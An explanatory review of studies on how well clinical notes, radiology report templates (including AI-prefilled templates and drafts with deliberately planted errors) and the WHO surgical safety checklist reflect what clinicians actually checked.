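*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) measured how closely emergency doctors' notes matched what they did. Observers followed nine trainee doctors through 180 patient visits at two hospitals, recorded audio and ticked off each part of the physical examination. To keep the doctors from changing their habits, the researchers told them the study was about how they used their time. Three other doctors withdrew when they learned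 its real purpose.

The notes typically claimed a review of 14 body systems, while the recordings supported five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed in the notes as reviewed. Much of the gap came from the phrase "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems for which the note described something they could have seen.

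These figures come from a few trainees in one programme, and observers may have missed a quick check or a later visit to the bedside. But the researchers gave the doctors the benefit of the doubt when scoring symptoms that could belong to more than one system, and the results hardly changed when a scribe helped write the note. An unconfirmed entry may still be true, since a patient whose ears nobody examined probably has normal ears, but it gives the reader no evidence about them.

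The unsupported entries were concentrated in examinations of body parts that seemed unrelated to the patient's complaint. The table shows how many documented examinations observers could not confirm.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, urinary and genital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat symptoms | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
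| Abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Berdahl and colleagues point out that the errors were therefore more common where they may matter less. That is reassuring if the doctor has understood the complaint, but less so for an overseer looking for a missed diagnosis, because the missing evidence may be in a part of the body that the doctor thought irrelevant. Pneumonia, for example, can cause abdominal pain. In eight of 45 visits for abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, the note described an examination of the heart or lungs that observers had not seen.

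The overseer cannot tell these entries from genuine ones, since "lungs clear" reads the same either way. Middleton similarly complains that notes full of clicked boxes leave a supervisor wondering whether anyone asked the questions. A reviewer can catch a false entry when it contradicts the rest of the record, though a false "lungs clear" would rarely do so. In *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education*, a reviewer told a student that the note described normally shaped breasts in a patient who had had both removed.

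The study gives only indirect evidence that payment rules caused the problem. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures led to different levels of inaccuracy, and doctors behaved much the same at both. But Medicare's rules applied nationwide, so the comparison could not show how doctors would write without them. The researchers still recommended that insurers stop rewarding long notes.

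### Copied text

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplication in all 104 million notes that staff at one Pennsylvania health system wrote about adult patients between 2015 and 2020. Their program marked any ten consecutive words as duplicate if the same words had appeared earlier in that note or in an earlier note about the same patient.

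By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate. Slightly more than half of the duplicate text came from the same author and the rest from someone else. The method misses paraphrases, so it probably understates how much information the notes repeat. It may also count standard wording from shared templates as duplicate, even though nobody copied it from another note.

The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the collection began in January 2015 and the first notes had few earlier notes to match. The health system also changed its inpatient software during the period. But the four common note types the researchers tracked also grew longer, which neither the matching method nor the starting date can explain.

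Copying can make a mistake look better supported than it is. If three more doctors copy "cough following a viral infection" into their notes, a later reader sees four entries that agree, although only one doctor made the judgement. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copies of an error can spread until nobody can correct them all. They cite earlier work linking duplication to medical errors, but their own study counted words and did not measure wrong diagnoses or harm to patients.

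They nevertheless regard copying as a rational response to how electronic records work. Each visit needs a new document, and most clinicians don't have time to search the old ones, so they copy what is still true to keep it in view. Without copying, the information would be scattered. Telephone notes contain little duplicate text, but they average only 42 new words each, so a reader would need about 12 of them to gather 500 new words, fewer than a single typical hospital admission note contains.

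Steinkamp and colleagues therefore advise against a simple ban. They suggest a shared document that staff update in place, with a history of every change. An overseer could then see who first wrote "viral infection" and when, instead of reading the same words in four notes.

### What a more specific template can change

A template can also prompt clinicians to record facts they would otherwise leave out. *Evaluating Improvement in the Documentation of Patient Progress Notes*, a recent audit of 511 notes, found at least one gap in every note it reviewed before staff adopted a SOAP-based format. Every section became more complete afterwards. *The effect of electronic health record software design on resident documentation* (Rodriguez Torres, Huang and colleagues, 2017) checked notes on dry eye at an American eye clinic for 30 recommended items. Average completeness ranged from 67.4% to 73.6%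 and changed significantly when the clinic moved to a new version of its software. Neither study's completeness figures show whether doctors examined patients more thoroughly or only recorded more.

*Embedded-structure template for electronic records affects patient note quality and management* (Sonoo, Iwai and colleagues, 2016) also looked at decisions. At the University of Tokyo Hospital, a short template opened automatically whenever a trainee began a note on an adult with a head injury. It asked about the findings that guidelines use to decide who needs a CT scan of the head, such as loss of consciousness, vomiting and signs of a skull fracture. The researchers compared 188 patients from July to December 2014, before the template was introduced, with 177 from the same months of 2015, when it was in use. Medical students who did not know which period a note came from judged what each one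 recorded.

The template made the notes easier to check. Before it was introduced, 18% of notes held too little information to show whether the guidelines called for a scan, even though senior doctors had reviewed them. That share fell to 9% afterwards. Care did not measurably change, however. Doctors scanned 81% of patients before and 86% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both periods, the notes did not support 27 of the 153 scans.

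The study's totals imply that before the template, nine of the 27 scans clearly fell outside the guidelines and 18 had notes too thin to judge. Afterwards, 17 clearly fell outside the guidelines and 10 had notes too thin to judge. A reviewer could therefore identify more questionable scans, although some may have had good reasons that the guidelines did not cover. The template gave reviewers a better record, but there is no sign that the senior doctors who reviewed the notes used it to prevent unnecessary scans.

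Sonoo and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results, in which templates for ankle injuries and blood clots improved records or adherence to guidelines without evidence of better patient outcomes. They also cite an exception, an asthma template that led doctors to prescribe more inhaled steroids, a standard preventive treatment.

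## Radiology report templates, blank and filled in by AI

Radiology offers better evidence than progress notes on whether a format prevents errors, because the scan stays on file and another radiologist can compare it with the report. When a doctor listens to a patient's lungs, only the note remains, so nobody can later check whether "lungs clear" was true.

A template can change what radiologists see on a scan, what they write in the report, and what the doctor who ordered the scan learns from the report. Suppose a brain scan shows a small aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. The radiologist may never look at that artery, or may notice the aneurysm but leave it out of the report. Or the report may mention it in a paragraph that the doctor skims. A field for blood vessels could help in each case, but evidence that it helps in one is weak evidence that it helps in the others.

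### What the radiologist sees

A template with a field for each structure can work as a checklist. Lin, Powell and Kagetsu (2014) tested one with residents, doctors training as radiologists, who were reading CT scans of the neck. With the template, residents missed fewer findings other than fractures, but there was no significant change in missed fractures. Doctors often order these scans because they suspect a fracture, so residents probably look for one even without a prompt, and the template helps more in places they would not otherwise have checked. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018) cites the study as evidence that structured reporting can reduce missed findings.

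The same three researchers and two colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite with a checklist for CT scans of the face. *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach* (Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues, 2012) describes its introduction at two training programmes. One programme required the checklist, and residents there used it for 85% of scans. Their share of scans with a missed finding rose from 15.7% in the year before to 27.2% in the six months after. At the other programme, almost nobody used the checklist, and the rate rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the 18 residents who answered a survey said the checklist hindered their search.

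Part of the rise may reflect better checking, because Powell and colleagues identified misses from the corrections that senior radiologists added to residents' reports. If a sinus is diseased and a free-text report doesn't mention the sinuses, a senior radiologist may let that pass, but a report that says "sinuses clear" is false and needs correcting. The share of scans with a missed acute injury also rose, from 6.6% to 10.2%. Better checking explains that rise less well, because a senior radiologist would presumably correct a missed injury in any format.

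Something other than the checklist may have changed too. Residents at the first programme who ignored the requirement missed findings in 21% of 62 scans, which is also higher than the earlier rate, although 62 scans are too few to be sure. The rate for residents who complied works out to about 28%.

Other before-and-after studies are more favourable to templates or show no change in accuracy. *Effect of standardized reporting template on turnaround times of on-call radiology residents' preliminary readings* (Mehta, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) studied urgent scans for pressure on the spinal cord or the nerves below it. According to Radiology Business' *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times*, the time to a first reading fell from 54 to 47 minutes, and residents detected the condition as often as before. Radiology Business also describes a Mayo Clinic study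 in which revisions of residents' reports on head and neck artery scans fell by half once they used a template. Some revisions may correct only wording, not a missed finding, so this result is only weak evidence about what residents saw.

In *Errors in oncology CT*, Gormly, Brown and Agarwal (2024) examined 134 cancer scan reports from a database of known errors. The radiologist had failed to detect something in 96% of them, and 92 of the 134 reports used a cancer template. They found no significant link between templates and errors, but a collection of faulty reports is poorly suited to finding one because it does not show how often radiologists used templates in correct reports.

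Bink and colleagues give the clearest examples of findings that were missed even though the template had fields for them. A neuroradiologist with 15 years' experience completed a template for 60 patients with newly diagnosed brain tumours, and the researchers compared the entries with free-text reports that other radiologists had already written. The template had fields for tumours, for blood vessels and for the type of signal that reveals a recent stroke. The neuroradiologist missed three findings that the free-text reports had included: a vestibular schwannoma (a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance), an aneurysm and a small infarct (an area of tissue killed by a blocked artery).

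Bink and colleagues suggest that a checklist can interfere with an expert's own way of searching, and that completing it can make the whole task feel finished. They recommend a second look for anything the template does not cover. This might not have prevented these misses, because the template covered all three kinds of finding.

The comparison was also uneven. The neuroradiologist worked alone without knowing the patients' clinical histories, whereas a trainee and a consultant had produced each free-text report in routine practice. The three misses in 60 patients therefore do not show that the template made the neuroradiologist less observant, although they do show that even an expert can fill in a field and still miss the relevant finding.

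### What the report says

The same study shows why templates appeal to people who want complete reports. Free-text reports did not mention the blood vessels in 60% of cases or the volume of the brain in 85%. In 30%, they did not indicate whether the tumour involved an area essential to functions such as movement or speech. The radiologists may have checked these things and left them out because they found nothing important, but a surgeon reading the report could not know that. However, the template had no field for a tumour's texture, such as cysts or dead tissue, which the free-text reports described more clearly.

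Software can also make reports less complete. In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2009) asked 34 residents to report the same 25 brain scans twice, four months apart. Everyone dictated in free text the first time. The second time, 16 dictated again and 18 used software that built sentences from menus. Johnson scored the reports out of 100.

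| | First round | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text both times | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Accuracy, free text and then menus | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Completeness, free text both times | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Completeness, free text and then menus | 68.7 | 54.3 |

The menus made the residents' reports slightly less accurate and much less complete, although every feature Johnson graded was in the menus. Before each report, the residents had watched a video of Johnson reading the scan and discussing the findings, so they had already heard the correct interpretation, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*. The researchers showed the videos to remove differences in diagnosis, so the lower scores probably arose when residents tried to enter what they knew into the software.

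The software's design may explain why. It offered phrases only after a resident chose a topic from a menu, so a topic the resident never opened may have left no visible gap, whereas an empty field on a checklist is easy to notice. Residents also complained that the software was slow and did not let them write what they wanted, although only eight of the 18 answered the survey.

Johnson graded every report and could probably tell the stock sentences from dictation, which may have influenced the scores. The study also tested only one commercial product, and Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports than Free Text* (2009) notes that the product's maker no longer existed.

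The neck, brain-scan and tumour studies are therefore compatible. A checklist can remind a resident to look somewhere, a menu can make it harder for a resident to write down what they already know, and an expert prompted to look in the right place can still miss what is there.

Critics of menus often say that menus draw radiologists' eyes away from the image. Johnson and colleagues could not test this, because they did not track the residents' eyes and had already supplied the interpretation. Two small eye-tracking studies had opposite results. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze and Image Analysis Behavior* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Harris and colleagues with five brain scans, in which structured reporting slowed readers down and drew their attention from the image to the report. Khoobi and colleagues found the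 reverse with chest radiographs. One likely reason is that their free-text readers typed, and so had to look at the words, while those in the pilot dictated and could keep looking at the scan.

Most research on radiology templates can't show whether they help people catch errors. A systematic review, *Structured reporting in radiology*, identified 63 experimental studies, 44 of layouts such as checklists and 19 of software that supplies content through menus. The reviewers gave only one study their highest rating for strength of evidence. Many of the others measured qualities such as completeness or clarity. *Structured Radiology Reports Are More Complete and More Effective than Unstructured Reports* (Marcovici, Stamoulis and colleagues, 2013), for example, found that raters preferred structured chest reports for both completeness and effectiveness, but those ratings don't show whether the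 radiologist had read the scan correctly.

### What the referring doctor takes from it

In *Free Text Versus Structured Format*, Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005) isolated the effect of format on readers by rewriting 12 free-text reports in a structured format with the same content. Sixteen senior medical students each read six reports in one format and six in the other, and answered ten multiple-choice questions about each report. The format made no significant difference to their scores, speed or number of correct answers per minute, and the experiment was large enough to detect small differences.

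AuntMinnie's *Format no factor in report efficiency* explains that the students could look back at the report while they answered. They averaged 8.35 correct answers out of ten and took nearly six minutes per case. Yet 73% of those who gave an opinion afterwards preferred a structured report, and only 20% preferred a narrative one. Their preference didn't reliably reflect their performance, as with the doctors who thought APSO notes had saved them time.

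In a later experiment on memory, Buckley and colleagues in Dublin asked clinicians to read four invented reports and answer questions without looking back at the text. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports*, the 148 who finished recalled 82.7% of critical findings from structured reports and 65.1% from unstructured ones. They chose the correct diagnosis 93.8% of the time with structured reports and 81.9% with unstructured ones.

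The two results could both be true, since headings might help a reader remember a report without making it easier to consult. But Buckley and colleagues used different cases for the two formats. The structured reports described a brain scan and a chest scan, and the unstructured ones described an abdominal scan and a scan of the heart's arteries. Readers did worst by far on the heart report, where only 51% identified both critical findings. One of these was a lung nodule, which is easy to forget in a report about the heart. If the 65.1% for unstructured reports is a simple average of the two, the figure for the abdominal report was about 79%, close to that for the structured reports. Most of the apparent benefit of structured reports may therefore come from one difficult case.

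Neither experiment included a wrong report, so neither measured whether readers could catch an error. Catching one would usually require looking at the scan. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a 2026 survey, 37 of 59 clinicians who work with neuroradiologists said they always reviewed the images themselves, and another 20 said they usually did. These were specialists used to brain scans, but a family doctor who receives a report on an abdominal scan often has only the report to rely on.

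### A full list of normal findings

Readers also draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. In a European survey, *The radiology report as seen by radiologists and referring clinicians* (2011), 50.1% of clinicians agreed that if a report does not mention an organ, the radiologist has not looked at it closely. Only 21% of the people invited to the survey replied, but later surveys had similar results. The figure was 54.0% at a Philippine hospital in the *C.O.V.E.R. Study* (Choa and Bosmans, 2018). In the rural survey *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, 63% of clinicians and 43% of radiologists agreed.

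This gives radiologists a good reason to list normal organs, since a referring doctor who assumes an unmentioned organ wasn't checked may order another test or worry needlessly. But the doctor may also assume that any organ listed as "normal" was checked. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) describes a 1995 survey in which many doctors preferred reports with detailed normal findings, even when the details added no information. The researchers speculated that the doctors took the details as evidence of a thorough examination.

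A list of organs is good evidence of thoroughness only if the radiologist checks each one before writing about it. Brady quotes Friedman's 1983 complaint that reciting the anatomy can become a "mindless litany", spoken without the eye movements that should go with it. Suppose a radiologist examines the liver and kidneys in an abdominal scan but forgets the adrenal glands. A report that covers only the liver and kidneys leaves about half of its readers rightly in doubt about the adrenals. A template that adds "adrenal glands: normal" falsely reassures those readers, because nobody checked the glands.

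Templates often add such text by default. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard practice in which radiologists start from a report that lists every finding as normal and change whatever is not. This saves a lot of dictation, but an unchanged line does not show whether the radiologist checked the organ.

It is less clear how often defaults lead to mistakes. *Structured reporting in radiology* lists a 2012 study in which prefilled templates by themselves had no effect on error rates or dictation time. In a 2014 study, some of the same researchers concluded that carefully built templates can help reduce errors. To avoid the ambiguity of a default, designers can leave each field empty and require a choice, so that "normal" at least shows that the radiologist selected it. This adds a click for every organ, and radiologists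 who make the same click hundreds of times a day may stop thinking about it.

### A template filled in by AI

An AI system can replace a template's default answer with one based on the patient's own scan. Khoobi and colleagues compared AI-filled templates with free text and ordinary templates. Their eight readers were four novices (two medical students and two residents) and four residents who had each reported between about 1,800 and 6,600 chest radiographs. Each reader reported 35 radiographs from intensive care in all three ways.

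The template had eight fields for heart size, lung congestion and, separately for each side, fluid around the lung, cloudy areas and collapsed tissue. Readers graded most findings on a five-step scale from "none" to severe. In the ordinary template, every field started at "none" or "normal", so it was not strictly blank. In the AI version, the fields started with the system's predictions, which the reader could keep or change.

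Six expert radiologists had graded the same radiographs, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. Khoobi and colleagues measured agreement with it using Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose experts see fluid on 30 of 100 radiographs. A reader also reports fluid on 30, and agrees with the experts on 84 of the 100. Two people who each picked 30 radiographs at random would agree on 58 of the 100 on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). The reader's κ is (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A reader who left every field at "none" would agree with the experts on 70 radiographs but have a κ of 0, because 70 is the agreement expected by chance from someone who always gives that answer.

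Khoobi and colleagues used a weighted version that also accounts for how far apart two grades are. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a four-step error, such as writing "none" for a severe finding, counts sixteen times as much as a one-step error.

The table gives the results for all eight readers, with false alarm rates and d' values calculated from the paper's counts. Here a false alarm is a finding that the reader reported but the experts did not, and d' measures how well readers told present findings from absent ones.

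| | Free text | Ordinary template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Reporting time per radiograph, seconds | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Findings present that readers reported | 84% | 87% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 27% | 33% | 23% |
| d' | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Gaze fixed on the radiograph, seconds | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| Gaze fixed on the report, seconds | 11 | 5 | 4 |

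The ordinary template saved time without making readers more accurate. It also made novices more likely to report abnormalities. They missed 78 findings in free text and 37 with the template, but their false alarms rose from 196 to 291. One would expect a default of "none" to make them report fewer abnormalities. Perhaps seeing a field for each finding made novices suspect it more often, and this outweighed the effect of the default.

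The AI's entries improved accuracy. Novices gained the most. Their κ rose from 0.54 with the ordinary template to 0.71, matching the more experienced readers who also had the AI's help. They missed about as few findings as with the ordinary template, and their false alarms fell to 161.

But the AI working alone scored 0.81. Readers who started from its answers would have matched that score by keeping all of them, so their changes, taken together, made the reports worse by the experts' standard. Khoobi and colleagues had told the readers that the system was a work in progress and might make mistakes, and six of the eight said afterwards that their trust in it was low. The researchers compare the result to radiologists' known tendency to override even correct suggestions from a system that seems experimental. This is under-reliance, the opposite of the automation bias that people usually fear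 from a prefilled form.

This result doesn't show whether the readers were good at catching the AI's errors, because Khoobi and colleagues do not report how many of the AI's entries were wrong, or how often readers corrected those and changed correct ones to wrong ones. Very different behaviour could produce the same final score. Suppose the AI fills in 280 fields and gets 30 wrong. One reader corrects 10 of the 30 errors but changes 40 right answers to wrong ones, ending with 60 errors. Another corrects none and changes 30 right answers to wrong ones, also ending with 60. To tell these readers apart, a researcher has to compare each entry before and after the reader's review, which the software could easily record.

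The eye-tracking results give some reason for concern, because novices looked at the radiograph for much less time when they used templates. They fixed their gaze on it for 28 seconds with free text, 17 with the ordinary template and 9 with the AI-filled one. More experienced readers changed little, from 8 seconds to between 6 and 7. Khoobi and colleagues conclude that structured reporting directs attention towards the image. The image's share of readers' gaze did rise, from about 61% with free text to 70% with the ordinary template, but readers looked at everything for less time. A shorter look may be a more efficient one, and novices were more accurate with the AI's help. But if the AI missed something, a novice who looked for a third as long would presumably be less likely to find it.

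Whether blank or filled in by AI, the template also led readers to concentrate on the areas its fields covered. They tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. Unlike the hospital's own template, the study's template had no fields for a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), broken bones or other abnormalities. The accuracy scores covered only the findings listed in the template, so they could not show whether readers missed more of the others.

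The readers showed no sign of false assurance. Six of the eight reported high confidence in their diagnoses when using free text, four with the ordinary template and five with the AI-filled one. Eight people are too few to show much, and the survey did not cover the referring doctors who would receive the reports.

The order of the sessions is a more serious weakness. Every reader used free text first, then the ordinary template and then the AI-filled one, on the same radiographs and with at least two weeks between sessions. Some of the time saved may come from practice. Khoobi and colleagues argue that remembering the images is unlikely to explain the later gain, because accuracy did not improve between the first two sessions. Free text was also at a disadvantage because readers had to type it and the researchers then had to translate words such as "mild" into the template's grades, which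 the experts had chosen directly.

### AI drafts with errors on purpose

Acosta and colleagues ran an early test of whether radiologists correct mistakes in a full report drafted by AI. Three readers, a qualified radiologist and two residents, reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from an AI draft for half of the scans and from the standard template, prefilled with normal findings, for the other half.

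The researchers simulated the drafts by having GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, insert the findings from the original reports into a normal template. In half of the cases, GPT-4 also added one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission. This let the researchers control how many errors the drafts contained, which is difficult with a real system.

The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI draft. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with the drafts and 0.38 with the template. That is about eight errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

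The readers probably removed many of the planted errors. About 15 of the 30 AI drafts must have contained at least 15 planted errors in total, and possibly as many as 45, but only about eight significant errors of any origin remained in the signed reports. However, some of the planted errors may have been too minor for the independent radiologist to count. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many the readers caught, so the detection rate is unknown. They compared drafts with and without planted errors separately against the all-normal template. Neither comparison showed a significant difference, but with so few reports, a substantial difference could have gone undetected.

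The display would have made invented findings easier to catch than omitted ones. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. A tumour that the AI had invented would stand out, and the reader could look for it on the scan. If the AI had left out a real tumour, the draft would show the unhighlighted text for a normal lung. An overall count of errors caught could hide this difference, so a larger study would need separate detection rates for invented and omitted findings.

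Acosta and colleagues, four of whom had ties to a company that develops radiology AI, call for a larger trial with drafts from real systems and with different types and frequencies of error. Half of the drafts in the pilot contained errors, which gave readers good reason to stay alert, but a radiologist whose AI is wrong once in 50 reports may gradually stop checking.

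## The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the surgical safety checklist in 2008. An operating team stops three times to go through a fixed list aloud. A radiologist usually completes a template alone, but the checklist has oversight built in because other people hear each answer and can object. The first hospitals to test it had agreed to join a research programme. Within two years, health authorities in Britain and Canada were requiring it, so researchers could compare its effects in hospitals that had volunteered and hospitals that had to use it.

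### Three pauses

The original checklist had 19 items. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists them in full, and the table condenses them.

| Pause | When | What the team confirms or discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign In | Before anaesthesia | Patient's identity, operation, site and consent; mark on the site; working oxygen monitor; allergies; breathing risks; preparations for heavy bleeding |
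| Time Out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and operation again; difficult steps, duration and expected blood loss; sterility and equipment; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display |
| Sign Out | Before the patient leaves the room | Name of the operation; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

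Suppose a patient needs the left kidney removed, but someone has entered the right kidney on the day's operating list. At the Time Out, the surgeon reads "right kidney" from the list. If a nurse compares that with the signed consent form, the team catches the error before the first cut. If the nurse is busy counting instruments and just says yes, the surgeon operates on the wrong side. The nurse can tick the box in either case, so the record doesn't show whether anyone checked the consent form.

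Some checklist items can help without anyone catching a mistake. The antibiotics item may prompt an anaesthetist to give a drug on time, and introductions may make a junior nurse more willing to speak up later. A fall in complications therefore doesn't prove that teams are catching more errors.

### Eight hospitals that agreed to take part

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%.

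The result reflects the checklist together with the support and training that came with it. Each hospital had a local investigator leading the project and managers who supported it. The researchers told each investigator where the hospital's practice fell short, sent a training video and visited in person. Local teams then taught the staff, and each hospital used the checklist in no more than four operating rooms.

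The researchers also counted how often teams took six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and confirming the patient's identity aloud. Teams took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards, so they still missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, which probably explains part of the fall in wound infections.

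But the six steps cannot explain all of the fall in complications. At one hospital, teams took all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork may be the reason, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held their briefings. They also could not exclude the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to do better when they know they are being studied. The fall in complications did not depend on whether a researcher was in the operating room, but staff knew about the project either way.

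### Ontario makes it compulsory

The Canadian province of Ontario required all its hospitals to use a three-part checklist from September 2009, according to *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016). From July 2010, hospitals also had to report publicly how often they used it.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital adopted the checklist and the other beginning three months after. O'Leary and colleagues made a similar comparison for children, using a one-year period before the requirement and another after it.

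| | Eight hospitals | Ontario, all ages | Ontario, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 | 116 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 | 14,458 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 | 14,314 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% | 1 death |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% | None |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% | 4.08% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% | 4.12% |

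Neither Ontario study found a significant improvement in deaths or complications. Among patients of all ages, the odds of dying were 9% lower after hospitals adopted the checklist (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The data therefore fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. They rule out the halving seen in the eight hospitals but not a smaller benefit. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths across the province in three months.

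### Why Ontario's result was different

Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher and former surgeon, argued in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study that an effect was unlikely to appear within three months, according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the 2009 study, agreed. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, he cited a programme in American veterans' hospitals, where deaths took three months to begin falling.

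But Haynes and colleagues had resumed collecting data in the first week of checklist use and found a large effect. Gawande answered that a few operating rooms with eager leaders can change in weeks, but a whole province takes longer. The children's study partly tests this, because its later period ran from October 2010 to September 2011 and still showed no improvement. However, some Ontario hospitals had adopted a checklist as early as 2008, so the "before" year probably included operations that already used one. With one death in nearly 29,000 operations, the study also could not show whether the checklist saved lives.

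Gawande's other objection was that Ontario's figures included too many safe operations. About 61% of patients had outpatient surgery, and a fifth of all operations were on eyes. Low risk is a reasonable explanation for why a checklist had few complications to prevent, but it doesn't explain the result on deaths. Before the checklist was introduced, 1.71% of patients who stayed in hospital died, slightly more than in the eight hospitals. Afterwards 1.58% died, a relative drop of about 8% that was not statistically significant.

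Leape's main explanation was that Ontario's teams had not really used the checklist, although hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes Leape's reply that "gaming is universal" and that whoever keeps the record for a compulsory checklist will make sure every box is ticked. Leape also noted that about 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had used a standard version unchanged. He took this as a sign that teams had not worked together to adapt it to their own operating rooms.

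Gawande compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He also described Ontario's programme as having no team training. The province did not require any. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme, though the quality of these is unknown.

Urbach and colleagues answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They observed that few critics had considered whether the checklist might be less effective than the early studies implied. Those studies had used the same before-and-after method that critics were now criticizing. Canadian hospitals had also long had to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity, so the checklist had less to add.

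The researchers compared hospitals that adopted the checklist early with those that adopted it late, expecting the early adopters to be keener on it, and found no clear difference in its effect. This is some evidence that compulsion was not to blame, although early adoption is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. If compulsion had turned a lifesaving tool into paperwork, we would expect the early adopters to have done better.

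### A trial in which every department gets the checklist

More before-and-after studies could not have settled the argument. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually receives the intervention, in random order. Five surgical departments started without the checklist and adopted it one at a time, three to four weeks apart.

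| Department | Baseline | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cardiothoracic | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neurosurgery | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Urology | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" entries form the wedge. At step 3, three departments have the checklist and two don't. If complications fall in all five at that point, the cause is probably something other than the checklist, such as a change in the season or in how staff record complications. If they fall in each department only after it adopts the checklist, the checklist is the more likely cause. The design also suits an intervention that doctors already believe in, because every department eventually gets it.

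Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% of those in which staff completed all three parts. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Staff completed the whole checklist in 2,263 of the 3,083 operations that should have had it (73.4%). The complication rate across all 3,083 was 12.4%.

These figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations with a partial checklist or none, also well below 19.9%. Part of the improvement therefore probably had another cause, possibly a change in the mix of operations. Orthopaedic surgery had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, and because the orthopaedic department started using the checklist first, its share of operations rose from 33% before the checklist to 55% afterwards.

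After adjusting for specialty, the patients' health, the date and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist. But this analysis left out the 820 operations without a full checklist. Urbach and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison, citing evidence from a Dutch hospital that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies and other high-risk cases. If the Norwegian teams did the same, leaving out those 820 operations would make the checklist look better.

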